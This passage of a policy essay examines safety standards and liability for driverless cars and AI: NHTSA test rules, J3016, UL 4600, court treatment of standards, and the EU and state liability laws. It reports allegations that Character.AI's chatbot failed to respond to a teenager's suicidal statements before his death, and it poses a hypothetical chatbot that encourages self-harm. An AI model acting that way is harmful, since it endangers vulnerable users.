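A federal safety standard must be objective. Since a 1972 court ruling, compliance has had to depend on measurements that other testers can repeat. To test whether a driverless car stops for a child, NHTSA would have to specify the size of the dummy, its starting position, the speed of the car and the moment when the dummy moves. Every manufacturer could then read the specification and prepare for the test.

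Marchant thinks this makes such tests a poor way to govern driverless cars. He argues that manufacturers can easily design a car to pass them, and that the real danger comes from *edge cases*, unexpected situations missing from the system's training data. An edge case is no longer unexpected once NHTSA has published a test for it.

NHTSA considered testing driverless cars on an obstacle course with varied weather, traffic and road conditions, but conceded that no course could reproduce every situation a car might encounter. The cars also differ in where they can drive. One might handle only quiet streets at up to 25 miles per hour, while another can use freeways. A software update could change either car's limits years after the manufacturer certified it.

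Marchant is right about edge cases, but many recent failures were more ordinary. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A repeatable test could cover both situations. Like today's crash tests, which reproduce only a few kinds of crash, it could set a useful minimum without establishing that a car was safe.

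### What the private standards cover

Private bodies have written their own standards while NHTSA has waited. SAE J3016 supplies the vocabulary, including the six levels of driving automation:

- At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives. The car may control its speed, its steering or both, but the driver has to supervise.
- At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions, and a person must take over when it asks.
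- At Level 4, the system also deals with its own failures, but it still works only in certain conditions, such as one part of a city.
- At Level 5, it can drive wherever a human driver could.

The J3016 levels describe how the designer has divided the driving between person and machine, not how well either does it, so a dangerous robotaxi and a safe one can both be Level 4. A person who ignores the road while using a Level 1 system is still the driver under J3016, which matters when lawyers argue over who was responsible for a crash.

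ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when every component works as designed, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic failures. Under ISO 21448, a hazard might be a working camera that misses a pedestrian against low sun, or a driver who trusts a system in conditions it cannot handle. Developers look for such weaknesses, list the situations that could trigger them, and change the design or restrict where the system operates. The standard applied mainly to driver assistance when NHTSA described it in 2020. The 2022 edition extended it to all levels of automation.

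ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same kind of analysis to AI components in road vehicles. If a developer trains a pedestrian detector on very few pictures of people in wheelchairs, the detector may fail to recognise them even when the hardware works and the code has no ordinary bugs. The document therefore covers how developers choose training data as well as how they test and monitor the finished model. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a type of ISO document that is quicker to produce and less permanent than a full standard.

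UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle and was written mainly for cars without a human driver. It requires a *safety case*, a structured written argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. A robotaxi company might claim that its cars stop for school buses, explain that they recognise the flashing lights and extended stop sign, and support this with results from simulations, test tracks and roads. The company has to do the same for other hazards, and UL 4600 includes criteria for an independent assessment of the safety case.

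These standards complement one another, since a company can use its ISO 21448 analysis as evidence in its UL 4600 safety case. But Marchant found in 2025 that no manufacturer had publicly committed to following any of the main private safety standards for driverless cars, although manufacturers' own experts had helped to write them. He explains that companies adopt compatibility standards because their products would otherwise not work with those of other companies, whereas following a safety standard costs money and creates legal responsibility. He proposes giving companies that conform some protection from liability.

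### How J3016 and UL 4600 changed

| Standard | Edition | Main changes | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 | January 2014 | First edition | Need for common terms |
| J3016 | September 2016 | Clearer scope, clearer differences among Levels 0 to 2, new terms | Lessons from discussions with stakeholders and from research projects |
| J3016 | June 2018 | More new terms, corrected errors, longer explanations | Frequently misunderstood concepts |
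| J3016 | April 2021 | Clearer difference between Levels 3 and 4, terms for remote support | Cooperation with ISO, further misunderstandings |
| UL 4600 | April 2020 | First edition | Need for a standard designed for driverless vehicles |
| UL 4600 | March 2022 | Clarifications and improvements | Stakeholders' suggestions and new research |
| UL 4600 | March 2023 | Coverage of autonomous trucks | Extension to another type of vehicle |

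The J3016 committee has been careful to preserve the taxonomy's basic structure. The second edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), made what the committee described as substantial revisions but kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of all six levels. This stability is useful because other documents rely on the levels, and changing the meaning of "Level 3" could change what those documents require.

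The committee cited errors and misunderstandings as its reasons for the third edition of J3016 (SAE International, 2018). For the fourth, SAE International (2021) worked with ISO through a joint group formed in 2018 and gave particular attention to readers whose first language is not English. In an interview, SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the committee's chair, Barbara Wendling, said she wanted J3016 to remain a kind of constitution, with other SAE groups writing more detailed definitions consistent with it.

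Her interviewer thought two of the new terms, "remote assistance" and "remote driving", were well ahead of the industry. Remote workers now help driverless cars through situations the software can't resolve, and NHTSA is preparing guidance on this five years after the committee defined the terms. A committee can define a practice before there is much evidence about it, because writing a definition doesn't require knowing how safe the practice is.

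*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a history that SAE published for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 first gave engineers common terms and later focused more on the people involved in automated driving. Much of this learning consists of finding out how readers misunderstood the previous edition.

Revisions of J3016 have slowed. The first four editions came 32, 21 and 34 months apart, and no fifth has appeared in the more than five and a half years since. SAE is supposed to review the standard at least every five years, though a committee can reaffirm the text without changing it. ISO lists its version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision. That version is a Publicly Available Specification, so it should expire in 2027 under ISO's six-year limit.

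UL has worked faster, publishing three editions in under three years. Marchant quotes a UL executive who presented the two-year gap between the first and second editions as proof that standards can keep up with changing technology. The gap shows that UL can publish quickly, but it is harder to tell whether the cars became safer as a result, especially without a public list of companies that follow the standard.

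### An argument instead of a pass mark

UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum test score, partly because driverless vehicles differ so much. A score that makes sense for a slow delivery vehicle may mean little for a truck on a freeway.

The statistics are a more basic obstacle. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, and a company wants to show that its cars do no worse. If the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, the probability of no deaths in *n* million miles is e^(−*n*/100), which falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. The company would therefore need to drive about that far without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. It can't drive that far before deploying the cars, and after each major software update, the earlier miles may no longer count.

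A safety case lets a company combine weaker kinds of evidence, but it is easier to get around than a pass mark, because the company may set out to prove that its car is safe and collect only the evidence that helps. This has happened with older technology. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors and the air force had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

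Supporters of UL 4600 reply that the standard was designed with this danger in mind. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the company must either address or justify leaving out, which makes it harder to skip an awkward subject. The company also has to keep checking its safety case against what happens on the road. If it assumed that its cars would recognise school buses and they don't, it has to correct the safety case as well as the cars.

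That is a good answer to the charge that anything can pass, but it depends on competent assessors who are willing to rule against the company. A numerical minimum for a few common situations would make their job easier and need not replace the argument. SAE is developing measures of driving performance in a separate standard, J3237, but according to Marchant it plans to leave the thresholds to regulators and the market. NHTSA wrote in 2020 that it did not know what the thresholds should be.

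### Uber, Cruise and the timing of revisions

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, was looking at her phone. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, in which the design is inadequate even though the sensors work.

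SAE published the third edition of J3016 three months after the crash that killed Herzberg. The changes were definitions, corrections and explanations, and SAE did not mention the crash in its stated reasons for them. The crash could more plausibly have influenced the first edition of UL 4600, since UL released preliminary versions in 2019, when the industry was discussing Herzberg's death. However, this evidence is only circumstantial.

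The Cruise crash came too late to influence any of the editions in the table. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month.

The crash bears directly on J3016's definition of a *minimal risk condition*, a state to which a person or system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't complete its trip. One example in the 2016 edition is a car that suffers a failure, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Cruise's car attempted much the same manoeuvre with a woman trapped underneath. The case would give the committee a good reason to reconsider the definition, although it is not exactly wrong, since J3016 was never presented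 as explaining when pulling over is safe.

Incidents have had a clearer effect on NHTSA. In July 2026 the agency warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Three weeks later NHTSA announced the first update of its voluntary technical guidance since 2017, with emergency responders and behaviour after a crash among the main topics. NHTSA did not name Cruise, but the topic of behaviour after a crash matches what went wrong in San Francisco.

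### What insurance claims show

Marchant cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's driverless cars with human-driven ones over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims (nine, compared with the 78 Swiss Re would have expected from human drivers) and 92% fewer bodily injury claims (two, compared with an expected 26).

The differences are too large to dismiss as luck, although a figure based on two injury claims is imprecise. Claims also capture minor collisions better than police reports do, because drivers and companies often fail to report these collisions but people usually want to be paid for the damage. However, Waymo employees took part in the study, and it covered only one company in a few cities. Other companies' cars may be much worse, and Waymo's may do worse in snow or on freeways.

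The study also provides little evidence about deaths. At a rate of one death per 100 million miles, a car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 78% chance of driving 25 million miles without killing anyone. Waymo's researchers later found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than for human drivers over 56.7 million miles, which is encouraging, but there are still few fatal crashes to compare.

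Claims also do not capture every danger. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting a child produces no claim, nor does one that delays an ambulance, unless somebody can show that the delay caused harm. Waymo could therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still need to fix both problems.

The Swiss Re study came out in December 2024, too late to inform any edition of J3016 or UL 4600 in the table. Its figures would have little bearing on J3016 anyway, since that standard sets no performance requirements. A company could include such data in its safety case under UL 4600, and a developer following ISO 21448 could use human crash statistics to decide how much risk to accept. In both cases the company, rather than the standards body, would set a target based on the data.

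### The regulator tries again

By 2026 NHTSA was planning the kind of rule it had thought premature in 2020. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in an interview republished by Claims Journal that the agency wanted to identify "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them. He wanted manufacturers to be certain whether a car met the requirements.

The legal constraint has not changed. The tests must be "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to the federal rulemaking agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget. NHTSA also intends to find measures that predict and track the safety outcomes linked to each competency. If it succeeds, crash data could influence a binding standard in a way they have not yet influenced the private ones.

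Bloomberg connected the effort with the recent mishaps. The agenda classifies the rule as deregulatory and lists another reason for it, the patchwork of state laws that companies currently face. Both explanations may be true, since a single federal test could protect the public from cars that ignore school buses and spare companies from satisfying dozens of state governments.

So far NHTSA has moved faster in removing requirements than in adding them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that federal standards were still designed mainly around human drivers. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human can drive, while keeping the required stopping distances. On the same day it withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme proposed in the last days of the Biden administration, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal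 Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Dropping the pedal requirement is reasonable because a car without a driver has no use for a pedal, but it does not establish whether the software brakes at the right time.

NHTSA also regulates individual companies without a general test. In July it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years without meeting some existing standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that the agency can update and expand this permission as the company's technology matures. NHTSA can adjust the terms of such a permission much faster than it can revise a federal standard, but they apply to only one company and a limited number of cars.

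NHTSA is paying for research for the general standard. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to gather data for the first performance standards. Hunton, a law firm that advises the industry, told companies this was their chance to define standards for NHTSA rather than wait for NHTSA to impose them. Companies would help set the test for their own products, as on the EU's AI committee.

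US Secretary of Transportation Sean Duffy seems to expect that tests alone won't be enough. In July, he asked Congress for federal standards tailored to driverless vehicles and for mandatory safety management systems, which would regulate how a company finds and handles risks. Together, these would combine a fixed minimum with the broader review of a company's work that a safety case is meant to provide.

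The timetable is already slipping. NHTSA had planned to publish a notice asking for comments on the performance tests in October 2026. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) described the notice as still in development in September, and Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a round-up of the agency's recent actions dated 19 November, does not mention it. Publishing it will bring NHTSA to the same formal stage as in December 2020, when it also published an advance notice asking for comments. Morrison wants the final requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but the consortium will still be gathering data that summer if it runs for its full three years.

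## Lawsuits over chatbots and driver assistance: what courts do with standards

In 2020 NHTSA could put off writing a safety standard for driverless cars because it lacked data, but a court can't put off an injured person's claim for that reason. Judges and juries therefore sometimes have to decide what a careful company should have done before any committee or regulator has decided.

Court decisions also matter to standards committees, because many people who draft standards work for companies that could be sued. How much lawsuits influence the drafts depends partly on what courts allow parties to prove with a standard.

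### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale hit off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds the evening before, but neither tug received it because the only radios on board, which were the masters' personal property, didn't work.

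In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owner of two tugs defended its failure to supply radios by pointing out that most tug operators did not supply them either. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that reasonable care is usually whatever careful people in a trade already do. But he wrote that "Courts must in the end say what is required," because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

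Hand found no industry custom to overrule, since one line supplied radios and the others left the matter to their crews. Lawyers nonetheless often cite the case as one in which a court overruled an industry's custom. Hand's remark about trades that are slow to adopt new devices was not needed to decide the case, but later courts have adopted it.

Hand also had unusually good evidence that the precaution would have worked. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable. Four other tows had taken shelter that day, at least three of them after receiving a milder forecast, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening report. Hand could therefore compare crews with and without a warning. Few AI cases offer such a comparison. Nobody can say with the same confidence what a suicidal teenager would have done if a chatbot had stopped the conversation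 and given him a crisis line number.

### How courts use standards as evidence

Hurwitz and Lu studied how courts now treat standards by searching Westlaw, a legal database, for decisions that mentioned industry or technical standards together with liability. They read the results and kept the 107 cases in which the standard had mattered to the court's reasoning. Most of those they discuss concern physical products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets.

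Hurwitz and Lu found that complying with a standard almost never wins a case by itself and that failing to comply is rarely enough to lose one. Courts consider what a party is trying to prove with the standard, whether it applies to this defendant and this danger, and when it was published. Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the parties disputed whether the jury should hear about a standard at all. A judge may exclude even a relevant standard if jurors are likely to mistake it for the law.

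The survey includes these examples:

| What a party wanted to show | Case | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| The company was careless or the product defective | *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* | Let the jury weigh ISO standards as one factor among several |
| A warning was inadequate | *Anderson v. Hedstrom* | Left a jury to choose between two competing standards for warnings |
| An expert's method was unreliable | *Milanowicz v. Raymond* | Excluded an expert who had listed standards without applying them |
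| A seller's claims were misleading | *Herrera v. Sherrill* | Allowed evidence that the seller advertised compliance without testing for it |
| The user had misused a hammer | *Whyte v. Stanley Works* | Excluded a voluntary standard because jurors might think it bound the user |

There are exceptions. In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer cannot defend a design in a strict liability case by showing that it followed a standard, because the state's courts treat compliance as evidence of the manufacturer's conduct rather than the product's safety. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), by contrast, the US Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several types of restraint, and the claim would have removed that choice. Some state legislatures also protect companies that follow particular standards. Without such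 support from a legislature or regulator, a private AI standard is only evidence.

A company that defended itself with a certificate for a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 would probably face a long dispute over its paperwork. It would produce its audits and risk assessments, and experts would disagree about whether they addressed the danger that caused the injury. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of a companion app for young people whose developer had a governance process that never considered conversations about self-harm. A jury could accept that the developer followed its process and still find the developer negligent.

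Companies' own policies can also be used against them. If a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for a particular danger and then skips the test, a claimant can use the broken promise as evidence of negligence. But the promise does not necessarily create a legal duty to everyone affected. In litigation over purely financial losses from Syngenta's genetically modified corn, a court refused to find such a duty merely because the company had adopted an industry policy.

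The survey covers only reported decisions, so it misses settlements and most jury verdicts. The cases come from many states with different rules, and the search terms favoured disputes in which lawyers had used phrases such as "industry standard". Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical analysis, so "almost never" is their judgement after reading the cases rather than a measured rate.

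They also used ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. After summarising the cases and outlining the chapters themselves, they had it look for further patterns and write the first draft of the survey and of the chapter on AI, which they then revised. To check the draft, they asked the model whether it had made anything up and told it to find an incorrect citation. These checks are weak because a model that has invented a case may also confirm that it is real.

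At least one mistake remains in the survey. A footnote cites *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which combines the name of a Pennsylvania case with the name and database number of a New York case. The main finding doesn't depend on that footnote, and Marchant reached much the same conclusion in his own review of the case law. But the mistake is a reason to read a case before relying on the survey's account of it.

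### Character.AI: lawsuits without a standard

Character.AI runs an app where people create and talk to artificial characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character. The lawsuit alleged that the company did not alert his mother or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Families in several other states also sued.

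No published AI safety standard was central to Garcia's case. She argued that a careful company would have taken certain precautions, especially with children. The closest thing to a standard was Google's internal safety requirements. Her complaint alleged that Google had earlier declined to release a chatbot that Character.AI's founders built while they worked there, because it didn't meet those requirements. If she had proved this at trial, it could have served much the same purpose as the one tug line that supplied radios, by showing that somebody in the industry already thought more caution was necessary.

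In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the main claims to continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, before any trial, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with five families on undisclosed terms, so no court has decided whether Character.AI was negligent or what precautions it should have taken. Hurwitz and Lu expect early settlements like these to slow the development of the law, while companies change their products to avoid further claims.

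The families may not have received any money either. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reported in October 2026 that the settlements were neither final nor paid. By then Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy. According to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses, but also the cost of computing power and AI staff. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) lists 3 and 4 December as the dates for a court hearing on the sale of its assets. The company has said it will close the platform if nobody makes a workable offer to keep it running.

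In late 2025, while the lawsuits were pending, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) lists this restriction among the company's new safety measures. The Los Angeles Times reports that the lawsuits prompted California politicians to pass bills on chatbot safety. Regulators and the press were also putting pressure on the company, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the lawsuits.

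The next changes may come through the bankruptcy court. CNA reports that 40 state attorneys general want any buyer to protect users' chat histories and improve the safety features. They could get safeguards written into a sale within months, but the safeguards would bind only one company and would not set a standard for other developers.

### Tesla and the meaning of "Level 2"

In the Tesla case, the company itself wanted the jury to hear about a standard. In April 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Tesla's Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

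Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016 to show that its system was only Level 2 and that the driver had to supervise it at all times. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the standard as unfairly prejudicial, but she refused, so the jury could consider it. In August 2025, the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million, assigning a third of the responsibility to Tesla and two thirds to the driver. About $200 million of the award was *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct instead of compensating the victim.

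J3016 could give Tesla only limited help, because the plaintiffs could win without disputing that the driver should have been watching the road. They argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and encouraged them to trust it too much, partly through its name. Jurors don't publish their reasons, so it is unclear whether the standard reduced Tesla's share of the blame.

The same definitions can also help plaintiffs. Hurwitz and Lu describe a separate class action over Tesla's advertising, in which customers say that "Full Self-Driving" implied a higher level of automation than the cars had. The levels help establish what a buyer could reasonably have expected.

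In February 2026 the trial judge in the Key Largo case refused to overturn the verdict, which Tesla had said it would appeal. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing in early 2026, but the state's motor vehicle department had brought its own case over the name, which explains the change more directly than the verdict does. There is no sign that the Key Largo case has led the J3016 committee to reconsider anything, and the committee had little reason to, since the dispute was over how Tesla designed and sold the system rather than how J3016 defines Level 2.

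### Standards published after the accident

Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself in March, and in September a committee publishes a standard requiring chatbots to interrupt such conversations. Whether the user's family can show the standard to a jury depends on what they want to prove with it.

A safety standard is poor evidence of what a company should have known before the standard was published. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, the Mississippi Supreme Court held that an IEEE standard from 1975 could not, by itself, prove what the industry had widely known in 1974. The committee must have been discussing the subject before it published, but its conclusions had not necessarily reached the rest of the industry.

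A later standard is better evidence that a precaution was possible. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, which involved a lift that tipped over, a federal appeals court let the plaintiffs' expert use an ANSI standard published after the machine was made to help show that a more stable design was feasible. The family in the chatbot case could likewise use the September standard to answer a claim that no chatbot could reliably recognise conversations about self-harm, but they would still need evidence that the technology had worked six months earlier.

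Judges can tell jurors to use the standard only for this purpose. The distinction is legally sound, but jurors will probably find it hard to keep in mind. A juror who learns that every new chatbot must have a safeguard may conclude that the old one should have had it too.

The rules are stricter for the defendant's own changes. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a repair or improvement made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. The claimant can still use it for other purposes, such as proving that the improvement was feasible if the defendant denies it. If Garcia's case had gone to trial, she could not have presented Character.AI's restriction on minors as an admission of fault. Most federal courts apply the rule only to the defendant's own measures, so it would not normally exclude evidence that an independent committee revised a standard.

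The risk of lawsuits could discourage committees from revising their standards. A committee member who works for a chatbot company may know that millions of people use her employer's product without a proposed safeguard. If the committee requires the safeguard, claimants will have a respected document showing that it was practical. She might vote to recommend it instead, or ask the committee to wait for more data.

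Companies also have reasons to want a revision. Marchant notes that claimants can attack an old standard as outdated, particularly in a fast-moving industry, so a company that follows a recent edition has a better defence for the products it sells now. Revision may also free a standard from old criticism. Hurwitz and Lu read *Norris v. Excel Industries*, a Virginia case, as a sign that courts may not apply a decades-old critique of one edition to a later one.

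Which incentive is stronger may depend on how many old products are still in use. A ladder manufacturer can't improve ladders it has already sold. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can add a safeguard for every user in one day, so it has fewer old versions in use and less reason to resist a stricter standard. Developers that let people download their models are closer to the ladder manufacturer, because they can't add safeguards to copies people already have.

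All of this is conjecture. The cases show what judges have allowed juries to hear, but not how committee members responded. Neither Hurwitz and Lu nor Marchant gives an example of a committee that delayed or weakened a revision because its members feared lawsuits. Such a motive would be hard to detect, since a member who fears liability can say that the evidence is too thin, and with AI that is often true. If committees published their minutes and drafts, researchers could compare companies' votes with the legal claims they faced at the time.

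### A partial shield and a partial sword

Marchant thinks courts should make more use of private standards in cases about driverless cars. If a manufacturer has followed them, that should count in its favour without deciding the case, which he calls a partial shield. If it has not, the claimant should be able to use the failure as evidence against it, a partial sword. Courts in most states already treat standards roughly this way. Marchant wants them to admit the standards routinely and give them real weight, and he wants state legislatures to confirm that they should.

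He expects that jurors without technical training would have something to compare the manufacturer's conduct with, and that manufacturers would have a reason to commit publicly to safety standards.

The shield would matter most for punitive damages. Marchant worries that jurors are especially harsh when a product sold as safer hurts someone. In many states, following industry standards is already a strong defence against punitive damages because it suggests that the company was not reckless. But courts have made exceptions for companies that ignored a remaining danger they knew about or rejected safer designs to save money. Without these exceptions, a manufacturer could meet a weak standard and keep quiet about a fault that its own engineers had found.

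The verdict against Tesla is a weak test of Marchant's idea. The jury awarded punitive damages although Tesla could point to J3016, but Marchant considers that standard of little use in deciding whether a vehicle was safe. A better test would be a case in which the manufacturer had followed a standard such as UL 4600.

The main objection is that companies have too much influence over the committees. Harry Philo, a lawyer for injured people, complained in 1965 that safety codes were a compromise between safe and unsafe practice and that industry used them to protect its profits. If he was right, a shield would let manufacturers write their own defence and make committee seats more valuable to them, which could worsen the bias.

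Marchant replies that these committees include outsiders and that the industry's experts generally want to make products safe. Marchant also argues that if a standard still favours industry, the claimant's lawyer can say so and the jury can discount it. This answer is reasonable where outsiders can find out who wrote the standard. But outsiders can't see the list of participants on the European AI committee, JTC 21, so a lawyer would have trouble showing that a handful of companies had shaped a particular clause.

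Balancing a committee with members from outside the industry can weaken its standard as evidence in court. In *Fayerweather v. Menard*, a Wisconsin court would not accept a ladder standard as evidence of industry custom because the committee had included such members. Marchant rightly calls this wrong-headed, since it penalises a committee for inviting the outsiders who make its work more credible.

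Marchant counts five main private standards for driverless cars and asks how much protection a manufacturer should get for following only three. No outside body certifies compliance with any of them, so a jury would have to decide for itself whether the manufacturer had followed a complicated technical document. Certification would help, but the result of a trial could then depend heavily on certifiers whom manufacturers pay.

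It seems justified for courts to treat compliance with a standard as some evidence of reasonable care if the standard sets real requirements, comes from a committee whose membership is public, and is recent enough to cover the danger in question. Few AI standards meet all three conditions so far. Courts also need some care in treating noncompliance as evidence of negligence, because a claimant could use it against a small developer that had good reasons to choose another method. As long as neither compliance nor noncompliance is conclusive, a court can correct for a standard that is too weak or too strict.

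### Europe's two liability directives

The EU planned two new laws on compensation for harm caused by AI but adopted only one. The European Commission proposed the other, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 for claims based on fault. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody had broken a duty of care, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output.

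For providers of high-risk systems, the relevant faults were mainly breaches of the AI Act, so following a harmonised standard might have given a company some protection from claimants as well as from regulators. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Each member state's own law still governs fault-based claims. Hurwitz and Lu point out that the AI Act's presumption of conformity applies to regulation and does not automatically extend to such claims.

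The new Product Liability Directive, the law that survived, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Under the new directive, liability is strict, and the claimant has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, so a European family in Garcia's position would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

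Complex software makes a defect hard to prove, so the directive helps the claimant in several ways. A person with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
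- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The second condition covers only mandatory requirements, so breaking a voluntary standard does not trigger it. Following a voluntary standard is not a complete defence either. The court must consider what safety people are entitled to expect, and the directive excuses a company for obeying the rules only where a legal requirement itself caused the defect. European law is close to *The T.J. Hooper* on this point.

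The directive also has a state-of-the-art defence, under which a company is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the best knowledge available, so a company can't defend itself by showing that its competitors, or the committee that wrote the standard, also missed the problem. Member states may restrict this defence.

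For software, the relevant time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, for example by supplying updates. Later standards therefore matter more than they do in most American cases. If a committee described a new danger in 2028, a company still updating its chatbot that year could hardly claim that the danger was impossible to discover. But the directive adds that a product is not defective merely because a better one comes out later, so a stricter standard would not automatically make earlier products defective. No court has yet decided how to apply the two rules together.

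The directive does not help some people, such as a job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software, because they have suffered neither an injury nor damage to their property. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination law or national rules on fault. The abandoned directive could have made it easier for her to get evidence from the software's provider.

The postponement of the AI Act also temporarily weakens the new rules. A claimant can use a breach of the Act's high-risk requirements to establish a presumption of defect only once those requirements apply. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028. Until then, a patient injured by an AI diagnostic tool has to rely on a breach of another safety law or on one of the remaining presumptions.

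## State laws that protect companies for following a named standard

A US state can set in law how much protection a company gets for following a standard, instead of leaving judges and juries to decide in each case. A *safe harbour* protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated condition. It may create an *affirmative defence*, under which the company wins if it proves it met the condition. A weaker version is the *rebuttable presumption*, under which a court assumes the company took reasonable care until the other side proves otherwise.

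Ohio created a safe harbour for data security in 2018. Colorado and Texas later offered protection to companies that follow NIST's AI guidance, and California considered rewarding developers whose models a private body had certified.

| Law | Standard | Edition | What compliance brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | One of several cybersecurity frameworks | Current one, with a year to adopt revisions | Defence to claims by victims of data breaches | In force |
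| Colorado, 2024 | NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an alternative | Latest version of NIST's framework | Defence against the attorney general, if the company also fixes the violation | Repealed before it took effect |
| Texas, 2025 | NIST's Generative AI Profile, or an alternative | Most recent version | Part of a defence against the attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, 2026 | Standards that a state agency identifies | The agency revises its criteria regularly | An audit counts as evidence in court | Signed, criteria not yet due |

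### Ohio's one-year rule

The Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* took effect on 2 November 2018. A business qualifies for protection if it has a written cybersecurity programme, follows it, and "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lists the frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. How much a business has to do depends on its size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

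Suppose a gym chain in Columbus followed version 1.1 of NIST's framework, and thieves stole its members' bank details. If the members sued for negligence, the chain could defeat the claim by proving that its programme met the statute's conditions.

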